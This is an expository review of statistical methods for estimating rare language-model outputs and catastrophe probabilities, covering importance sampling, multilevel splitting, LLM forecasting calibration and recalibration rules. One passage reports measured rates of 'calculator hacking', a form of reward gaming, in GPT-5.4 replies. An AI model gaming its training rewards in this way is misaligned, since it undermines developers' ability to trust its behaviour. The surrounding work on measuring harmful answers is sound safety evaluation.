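Wu and Hilton (2024) ran an early test of this approach on very small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of code, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities from roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary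 sampling.

Both importance sampling methods changed the inputs to make the chosen token more likely. One adjusted each position in the input separately, and the other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find words that mattered only in combination.

A third method worked from the model's activations, the numbers inside it that determine its output. It split the activations from each run into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It can give an estimate even when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. But it assumes that the two parts are independent, when they are only uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. When Wu and Hilton gave the method many more runs, it improved for a while and then stopped improving while still less accurate than importance sampling, so more of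 its error came from the false assumption than from chance. Multiplying separate failure rates for the valve and scrubber also wrongly assumes independence.

To compare the methods, they used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate r, it is

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1.

The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. On the largest model, the average loss was 2.62 for the best constant guess, 2.16 for the activation method, and 1.92 and 1.48 for the two importance sampling methods. These gains over the constant guess were modest, and Wu and Hilton had first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a regulator would not have.

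### Whole answers

A single token is rarely dangerous, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers to estimate the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given query. The researchers alter the model's activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one.

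A single answer is a poor test of whether a model will ever respond harmfully to a request. One version of Meta's Llama model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once, choosing the likeliest token at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times, sampling tokens at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally matched the frequencies from these 10,000 answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

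The check is weak for the smallest probabilities. If the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples would contain only one on average, and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found none. The method also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer about 1 time in 1,000.

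The wording of a request mattered far more than these sampling errors. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to trick the target. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when people ask for the same thing in their own words. Angell and colleagues also used 30% of the paraphrased requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. The forecasts were fairly accurate, but both groups again came from the same source.

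Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that does not require altering the model. They cut an answer at some point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favours extreme answers, and repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times. Finally, they correct for the rule's bias. They used the method to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories would write text that is very hard to read.

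With about 400 million tokens for each method, ordinary sampling found few or no extreme stories, while the biased method reached probabilities orders of magnitude smaller. The true values there are unknown, so Dorman and colleagues could only check whether the estimates were stable. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates in the tail by nearly their own size, and the researchers concluded that these estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the extreme stories were meaningless repetitions of a syllable, to which the model still gave a high probability. A tester who looked only for long words and complicated sentences might have missed them.

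### Reaching the tail in stages

Multilevel splitting also multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, with the advantage that the computer can create the early steps on purpose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it to estimate how often a model will waste computing power by writing an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

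They begin with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest answers. They then make small changes to those prompts and keep only changes whose answers are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, until they have 1,000 again. From these they take the longest 100 and repeat. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. Each stage had a probability of 1 in 10, and in the last group 33.5% of the prompts reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is

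0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 queries, in which ordinary sampling would have found about one such answer.

This method avoids the error in the chemical plant example because it measures each probability among prompts that have already passed the earlier stages. But it assumes that the small changes explore those prompts thoroughly. If all 100 survivors are of one type, the method may never find another type that leads to longer answers. It also needs a scale, such as length, on which mild cases lead towards severe ones. Eshra and colleagues compared it with ordinary sampling in four settings and found close agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

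They built each prompt, a string of tokens, from random numbers using a language model's "vocabulary map", the numbers the model uses to represent each token. Their estimates depended heavily on which model's map they used.

| Model tested | Very long answers, prompts from its own map | Very long answers, prompts from Qwen3-0.6B's map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.9% |
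| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The two columns cover different prompts, so neither is more correct. Eshra and colleagues call the results "controlled reference measures" and say the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in actual use. The prompts were unusual, since a safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude could answer.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

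Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the activations of Wu and Hilton's small models. They also proposed a score that remains finite when an estimate is zero, which the Itakura–Saito loss does not. For a true probability p and an estimate r, the penalty is

∫ₚʳ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt,

multiplied by p^(α−2) so that errors of the same ratio count about equally at every probability. The tiny number ε keeps the penalty finite, and α determines how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. With ε left out, the penalties are:

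| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

The choice of α reversed the ranking of the methods. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had an average penalty of 28 on the largest model, compared with 47 for Wu and Hilton's activation method. With α = 2, its penalty was about 4,500, compared with about 860 for the activation method. Wu and Hilton's method tends to overestimate, which protects it from the worst penalties. Both scores are proper, but a regulator choosing between imperfect methods still has to decide how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

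Parulekar and Liu also repeated some estimates five times. The repeated runs usually agreed within about 25%, but the errors typically varied between tokens by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the kind of input. A developer could therefore get nearly the same estimate five times and still be badly wrong. Much of the error seems to come from the assumed distribution of the activations. On the hardest kind of input, assuming a bell curve made 11 of 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low, while assuming a distribution with heavier tails did so for only one. Parulekar and Liu could detect these errors because they had the results of billions of runs. They describe their method as a diagnostic, not a way to certify safety.

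### Comparing simulation with real use

A developer can make a simulation more like real use by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and OpenAI's existing models, removed the last reply and had a new model write another. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies to predict how common each would be after release, then counted them again in actual use. For GPT-5.4, they finalised the predictions before looking at the outcomes.

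Across three releases, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual ones. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. If the simulation had reproduced the real environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

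The simulation was not clearly more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. It was more useful when rates changed substantially, beating that assumption for eight of the 11 rates that rose by at least half or fell by at least a third.

This study provides the best evidence about actual use of any of these studies, because it compares forecasts with what users later encountered. But the same AI graders labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so any kind of misbehaviour they overlooked would be missing from both counts. The study also excluded business customers and conversations with attached files, and it was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or higher.

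A bad reply is also only one step towards a catastrophe. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and gives dangerous help in one reply per billion, or 365 times a year. To keep the annual risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, each of those replies would need less than about a 1-in-3.65-million chance of causing one. Querying the model cannot measure that chance, because it depends on who receives the reply, what they do with it and whether anyone stops them.

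## Language models' confidence on unfamiliar questions

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similar disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

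This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learned from much the same text and may be repeating a number that is common in it. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, then by the formula for effective sample size, 241 models provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. Good calibration on questions with known answers would be a better reason to trust the 10%. Some language models are well calibrated on such questions, but the result depends on the questions and on the method of measuring confidence.

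### Token probabilities, stated percentages and repeated answers

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. If the question is whether a certain dam will fail within ten years, the model might give the token "yes" a probability of 4%, write "about 15%" when asked for a percentage, and answer "no" in all 50 repeated attempts. People call each of these results the model's confidence.

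A token's probability is easy to interpret only when a single token settles the answer. A percentage the model states is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, but not how often those people are right. Agreement across repeated answers measures how consistent the model is, which may differ from the chance that its answer is true. If asked 50 times whether a dam will fail, a model that always picks the likelier option would answer "no" every time if the chance of failure were 1%, and also if it were 40%.

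These measures can differ widely. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared two of them on the same answers and found that stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points above the token probabilities and 60 to 78 points above the models' accuracy. The models included small ones such as Gemma-3-4B, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly, so the gap is probably smaller for the best models. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but that this information was almost unrelated to the activation pattern associated with their stated confidence. Good calibration on one measure is therefore little evidence of good calibration on another.

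### How training creates calibration and disturbs it

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, using the logarithmic score. Suppose that whenever the model gives some continuation a probability of 70%, it is right only 60% of the time. Its average penalty on those passages is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696,

and it would fall to 0.673 if the model gave 60% instead. Training tends to find easy improvements like this one, so the token probabilities end up roughly calibrated on text like the training data.

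Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They sample many answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. To correct an error in that share, a model must be able to predict which group its answer will fall into before it starts writing. Models that had received only the first stage of training could apparently do this for short answers. On four sets of questions, models of many sizes were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

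Calibration became unreliable when the models reasoned step by step before answering, because it is harder to predict where a long chain of reasoning will end. It also became unreliable after developers trained the models further by rewarding correct or popular answers. If one answer is right 70% of the time, a model rewarded for each right answer does best by always giving that answer, so its repeated answers agree 100% of the time even though only 70% of them are right.

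In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that image classifiers became less well calibrated as the pictures became more distorted. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions, but that their predictions of whether they knew an answer were less well calibrated on new kinds of task. OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training had made GPT-4 less well calibrated.

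Even the first stage of training does little to correct very small probabilities. If a model gives 1 in 1,000 to something that happens 1 time in 10,000, correcting the error lowers its average penalty by only 0.00067, about a thirtieth of the gain in the 70% example. Rare subjects also give training few chances to correct anything, and more data helps slowly. In a simple model of text from *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), the chance of producing a token too rare to have been learned properly is proportional to

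m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the amount of training data and α describes how quickly words become rarer. For ordinary text α is close to 1. If it is 1.1, ten times as much data reduces the chance by only 19%.

Calibration on text also differs from calibration on events. Newspapers report explosions at chemical plants but not the days when nothing happens. A model could predict perfectly how often news stories about these plants report an explosion and still greatly overestimate how often the plants explode.

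### When the questions change

A question is out of distribution if it is unlike the data that developers used to train a model or to measure its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument applies only when each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the training data, so it gives no guarantee for out-of-distribution questions.

A model's probability estimates can become wrong when the mix of inputs changes, even if each kind of input still indicates the same risk. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a toxic release after any warning report from a chemical plant. This was right on average when half the reports concerned small leaks and half concerned pressure surges, which are more dangerous. If 90% of the reports from a new type of plant concern surges, 10% is too low, although leaks and surges are each as dangerous as before.

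The base rate may change even if dangerous and harmless cases each look the same as before. Suppose a model learned from forecasting questions on which the event happened 30% of the time. It now reads evidence that is 20 times as likely if a project is safe as if it will end in catastrophe. If the model starts from 30%, this evidence lowers its estimate of the risk to about 2%. But if only 1 such project in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, the correct probability is about 1 in 200,000, so the model's estimate is about 4,000 times too high.

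The relation between inputs and outcomes may also change. Suppose outbreaks with 50 severe cases in a single town have nearly always died out, and a model gives them a 1% chance of becoming a pandemic. If a new virus spreads before people have symptoms, the right probability for the same report might be 30%. A regulator could notice the new mix of plant reports before any accident by comparing them with the old ones, but this wouldn't reveal the change in the virus, because the outbreak reports would look the same until the outcomes differed.

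A question about an unprecedented catastrophe probably differs from ordinary questions in all these ways, and there are no outcomes from which to measure how much. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) still lists calibration under such shifts as a task for future research.

### Recent results on stated confidence

On questions with known answers, the best models are now about as good as a person at stating their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing,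 including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, which scored 0.367. Brier scores also reward accuracy, so these results don't measure calibration alone.

A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best models usually stated 25% confidence, but they guessed right considerably more often than that. A default of 25% is sensible for a question with four options, but no comparable default exists for a catastrophe that has never happened.

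Models do less well when they must forecast from memory. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no other information provided. On questions settled from the end of June 2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the base rate. Three of the four have training cut-offs later than June 2025, so they may already have seen some of the answers.

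The newer Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1, but scores varied more between subjects than between Claude models. Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics, although the geopolitics score comes from only 34 questions. A model's average score may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular subject, as it was for the human forecaster who was calibrated on elections but not on new technology.

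### Growth that stops

A study published in May 2026 tested models on situations where a trend breaks. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave up to 29 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, the early part of a series of numbers or a description of a changing situation. Each model had to give five values for a later quantity, with a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of being too high. The researchers scored the resulting distribution with the continuous ranked probability score,

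CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, y is the outcome, and the bracket is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. This amounts to asking "will the value be at most z?" for every possible z and adding up the Brier scores. They then compared each model's average score with its rank on an index of general capability.

The first test used simulated worlds from Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build rival empires. AI players played the games, and the researchers stopped them partway through. The models then read a report on the state of the world and forecast each empire's treasury, territory, population, cities, technologies and overall score. More capable models were more accurate at the shortest horizon but less accurate at the longest, with rank correlations between capability and accuracy of +0.67 and −0.42. The reversal appeared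 for the four quantities that often collapse in the game, but not for technologies or overall score, which are protected from lasting decline. When each quantity was tested separately, only the treasury result was statistically significant.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced their spread. They gave the models 60 days of growth as unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they used series that grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. They also tested the models on real data.

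| Data | Forecast horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Linear growth, then a drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

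An appendix to the study describes the result for linear growth as null instead of positive, but more capable models did not do worse under either description. A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the reversal, which occurs when growth has been accelerating beforehand. Influenza, whose seasonal peaks are less extreme, showed no reversal.

The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the growth had stopped, so these results can't show how often models would fail in ordinary use. The measles data are better evidence because they include all 1,339 usable seasons from individual states, whether or not the outbreak was severe. More capable models were better at forecasting measles two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64.

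More capable models often differ in other ways too, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Llama 3.1. The larger models did worse than the smaller ones on the simulated epidemics, and later training made both sizes worse. It increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

### Too much growth in the upper tail

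Most of the extra error came from the 90th percentile, the value that a model gave a 10% chance of being exceeded. The penalty for this value is 0.9 for each unit the outcome is above it and 0.1 for each unit the outcome is below it. Suppose one model puts the 90th percentile for an outbreak at 1,000 cases, and a more capable one extends the exponential trend and puts it at 100,000.

| Actual cases | Penalty for 1,000 | Penalty for 100,000 |
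|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 9,950 |
| 20,000 | 17,100 | 8,000 |

The second model does better if the outbreak keeps growing and much worse if it fades. If it fades nine times out of ten, the first model's average penalty is 1,755 and the second's is 9,755.

The more capable models gave wider ranges than weaker models, so they were not simply ignoring the chance of disaster. Their 90th percentiles were better calibrated in the ordinary sense, because more of the outcomes fell below them. The share of outcomes below their 10th percentiles was about the same as for weaker models. The difference was that they allowed for more further growth. Allowing for too much growth exaggerates the danger in an epidemic, where continued growth is the disaster, but in a housing boom, where the disaster is the crash, it exaggerates the boom. A regulator therefore can't correct for this error by raising or lowering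 every estimate.

Knowledge of the relevant history did not reliably improve forecasts. When Merrill and colleagues told the models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting and when the outbreak began, the more capable models became the better forecasters again. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crises in 46 of 48 direct questions. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

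Sixteen weeks ahead, only 21% of measles outcomes on average fell below the models' 90th percentiles, so most forecasts were far too low. But a few models had average errors above 100,000 cases, compared with roughly 400 for some of the best. Those high averages must have come largely from a small number of enormous overestimates. Leaving out the three Mistral models, which were among the most accurate, shrinks the correlation from −0.40 to a statistically insignificant −0.20.

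### How yes-or-no scores hid the problem

Benchmarks for AI forecasting usually ask yes-or-no questions, and the more capable models looked better on these. Merrill and colleagues converted the game forecasts for the four vulnerable quantities into probabilities that each quantity would exceed its median outcome. For the same forecasts, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the continuous score. In the outbreak example, both models might give a 40% chance of more than 300 cases. They would then get the same score on a yes-or-no question about that threshold, even though their 90th percentiles differ by a factor of 100.

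This also limits what the study implies about a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. On measles, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds the researchers tested, but 10% of outcomes exceeded even the highest threshold. These models may therefore be better at estimating the chance of a fairly bad season. The researchers did not test anything as extreme as a threshold that only 1 outcome in 10,000 exceeds, where an inflated upper tail could make the estimate far too high.

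### The dispute over superforecasters

AI models now forecast very well on ordinary questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives models news and current prices from a prediction market. On 1,367 events settled by October 2025, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 compared with the market's 0.069. But 76% of the events were in sport. Betting on GPT-5's forecasts also returned only 94 cents per dollar, so a model could match the market's accuracy without identifying where the market was wrong.

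ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose results were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all reached that level by July 2026. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms.

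Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems have kept improving since. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result. But the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

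Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying the market prices they receive. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, compared 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of comparisons. This was a hard test because the forecasters had received prices ten days older.

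The prices clearly helped the benchmark's own models, which scored 68.1 on its index with them and 51.5 without them. Always answering 50% would score 50, and submitting the old price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system and the superforecasters scored higher, at 76.6 and 75.6, so neither was merely copying the prices, although the superforecasters had seen them too.

The best AI systems have therefore caught up with the superforecasters' 2024 results on this benchmark. It is less clear whether they would match a team of superforecasters today, which matters more to a regulator who wants advice on an election or an interest rate than to one assessing an unprecedented catastrophe. No market has a well-informed price for such a catastrophe, and superforecasters have no tested record on such events for an AI system to match.

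### Estimates below the range of the tests

These benchmarks reveal little about very small probabilities. Prophet Arena's calibration charts put all forecasts between 0 and 10% in a single group, so a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is grouped with one of 9%. ForecastBench includes many unlikely events, since about half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, but its Brier scores barely differ between a forecast of 1% and one of 0.01%.

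Training a model specifically to forecast can leave the same gap. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained an open model on 7,076 questions about news events, using proper scoring rules as rewards (*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, 2026). With the logarithmic score as the reward, the model's expected calibration error on new questions fell from 0.110 to 0.043. However, to keep the calculations stable, the researchers treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%. A forecast of 1 in a million therefore earned the same reward as 1 in 1,000 whether or not the event happened, so the training could not teach the model to distinguish them.

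Models may also fail to widen their estimates when a question becomes less familiar. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared how human experts and language models simulating experts estimated the damage criminals might do with AI at three levels of capability. The human experts gave more probability to extreme losses as they moved from current AI to capabilities nobody had yet seen, while the simulated experts showed no clear change. The comparison covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, and nobody knows the true losses at the higher levels. But the human experts were more sensible in this respect, because an estimate for a situation without precedent should normally be less certain.

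A model's good average calibration is still a reason to consult it about the parts of a risk that resemble ordinary questions, such as how often a certain valve fails or whether a government will approve a project. It is much weaker evidence that the model's probability for the catastrophe itself is accurate. GPT-5's calibration error on Prophet Arena is 0.042, which is 420 times a risk of 1 in 10,000. Its errors on very unlikely events may be much smaller, but the average does not show whether they are.

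## Recalibration methods and what they do to small probabilities

Recalibration corrects forecasts whose errors follow a regular pattern. An analyst fits a rule to past forecasts and their outcomes, then applies the rule to new forecasts. For example, if events to which a language model gives 90% happen only 75% of the time, the rule changes 90% to 75%. This often works well for probabilities that the source has used many times, but for a stated risk of one in a million, the result depends mostly on the mathematical form of the rule.

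### Fitting a curve

John Platt proposed the best-known rule in 1999 for classifiers whose scores were not probabilities. When the source already gives probabilities, analysts usually apply Platt scaling to their log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b.

They choose the slope a and the shift b that give the best logarithmic score on past forecasts. A slope below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a slope above 1 pushes them away. The table shows the effect of three slopes when b is zero.

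| Stated probability | Slope 0.7 | Slope 0.8 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36% | 34% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| 1 in a million | 63 in a million | 16 in a million | 1 in a billion |

Recalibrating a 30% forecast with a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.8 changes the result by only two percentage points, and an analyst would need about 2,500 forecasts of 30% before that difference reached two standard errors. The same change in slope alters a one-in-a-million forecast by a factor of four, because the recalibrated probability p′ is roughly pᵃ when p is tiny, where a is the slope. Some builders of AI forecasting systems use slopes above 1 because their models' forecasts are too close to 50%. That may improve their average scores, but a slope of 1.5 also makes a one-in-a-million estimate a thousand times smaller.

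Knowing the slope exactly would not solve the problem, because the true relation may not be a straight line in log-odds. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use a version of Platt scaling that takes the stated probability itself:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ap + B)).

With A = 4 and B = −2, this curve stays within three percentage points of the log-odds curve with slope 0.8 for every forecast between 20% and 80%. Telling them apart using forecasts in that range would take a lot of data. Yet the log-odds curve turns a forecast of one in a million into 16 in a million, while the first curve turns it into 12%.

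Temperature scaling does a similar job for a model that chooses among several options. The model computes a score zᵢ for each option, and the analyst divides every score by a temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly among the options. With two options, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature of 1.25 has the same effect as a slope of 0.8.

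Both methods need known answers. Where no outcomes exist, an analyst might use experts' verdicts instead. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) studied nine combinations of small models and datasets in which many people had labelled each item. In all nine, a temperature fitted to the majority label left the model too confident compared with the spread of human judgements. The temperature that best matched the spread was 1.26 to 3.48 times as high. A risk model fitted to a panel's majority verdicts could likewise understate the panel's doubts.

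### Counting in bins

Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the curve. The analyst sorts past forecasts into bins, such as 0–5% and 5–10%, and replaces every new forecast in a bin with

p′ = (events in the bin) / (forecasts in the bin).

Suppose the bottom bin holds 1,000 forecasts and none of the events happened. Every new forecast in that bin is then recalibrated to zero, whether it was originally 4% or one in a million. A forecast of zero receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if the event happens, so analysts often smooth the count. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event, which gives 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. Adding half of each gives about 0.05%.

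If the legal limit is 1 in 10,000, every project in the bottom bin passes without smoothing, but with Laplace's rule they all fail until the bin holds about 10,000 forecasts without an event. Records for AI forecasters are much smaller than that. The forecasting platform Metaculus scored 173 AI systems on 297 questions about events in early 2026. Even if all 297 had been unlikely events that didn't happen, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 0.33%. Having 173 systems would not help, because they all forecast the same outcomes.

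Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. If yᵢ is 1 when event i happened and 0 when it did not, the method finds the function g that minimises

Σ (g(pᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

on condition that g never falls as p rises. It does this by merging neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order. If 20% of the events forecast at 10% happened, but only 10% of an equal number forecast at 20%, both groups become 15%. The result is a staircase, and its bottom step is usually zero. If 2% was the lowest forecast that an event ever followed, isotonic regression turns every forecast below 2% into zero.

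All these rules use only the stated probability, so none of them can separate dangerous projects from harmless ones with the same stated risk.

### Correcting for a different mix of cases

Reweighting can help when the mix of cases changes but the risk of each kind stays the same. Take the earlier model that gave every warning report from a chemical plant a 10% chance of a toxic release, when half the reports concerned leaks and half pressure surges. Suppose the true risks are 2% after a leak and 18% after a surge, and 90% of the reports from a new type of plant concern surges. The analyst gives each old report the weight

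w = (share of this kind among new cases) / (share among old cases),

which is 0.2 for leaks and 1.8 for surges. The weighted frequency is

0.5 × 0.2 × 2% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 18% = 16.4%,

which is right for the new plants. The price is a smaller effective sample, since 1,000 old reports now carry about as much information as 610 equally weighted ones. The loss grows as the new cases become less like the old. If the new plants have a hazard that no old plant had, the formula divides by zero.

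If the base rate changes while dangerous and harmless cases each look the same as before, the analyst can shift the log-odds:

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate).

The earlier model, which learned from questions with a base rate of 30%, gave a project a 2% risk of catastrophe. The corrected risk depends on how often such projects end in catastrophe.

| Assumed base rate of catastrophe | Corrected risk |
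|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The formula is sound, but it requires the frequency of catastrophe among projects of this kind, which is very close to what the regulator was trying to find out. Any error in that frequency directly causes an error in the answer.

Analysts can sometimes estimate a new base rate before they know any outcomes. If a model flags every dangerous project and 1% of harmless ones, and it flags 3% of a new batch, then about 2% of the batch is dangerous. But if the new projects are all harmless and slightly unusual, the model might flag 1.05% of them instead of 1%. The same calculation would then imply that 1 in 2,000 is dangerous, five times the legal limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), written for people who build fast decision models, still lists calibration under distribution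 shift among the open challenges.

### Guarantees for groups and ranges

Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated not only overall but also within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. For each group S and each forecast value v, it requires that

|average outcome − v| ≤ α

among the cases in S that received the forecast v. An algorithm searches for a group with a gap larger than α, shifts the forecasts for that group and repeats, much as Roth and colleagues do when two models disagree. If "surges" and "leaks" are both on the list, the forecasts stay calibrated when only the mix of the two changes.

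The guarantee is weak for small risks because α limits the absolute error. If α is 0.01, a forecast of zero is acceptable for a group whose true risk is 1%. Meeting an α of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of past cases for each group and each forecast value. The new cases in a group must also resemble the old ones, and an unprecedented technology belongs only to very broad groups.

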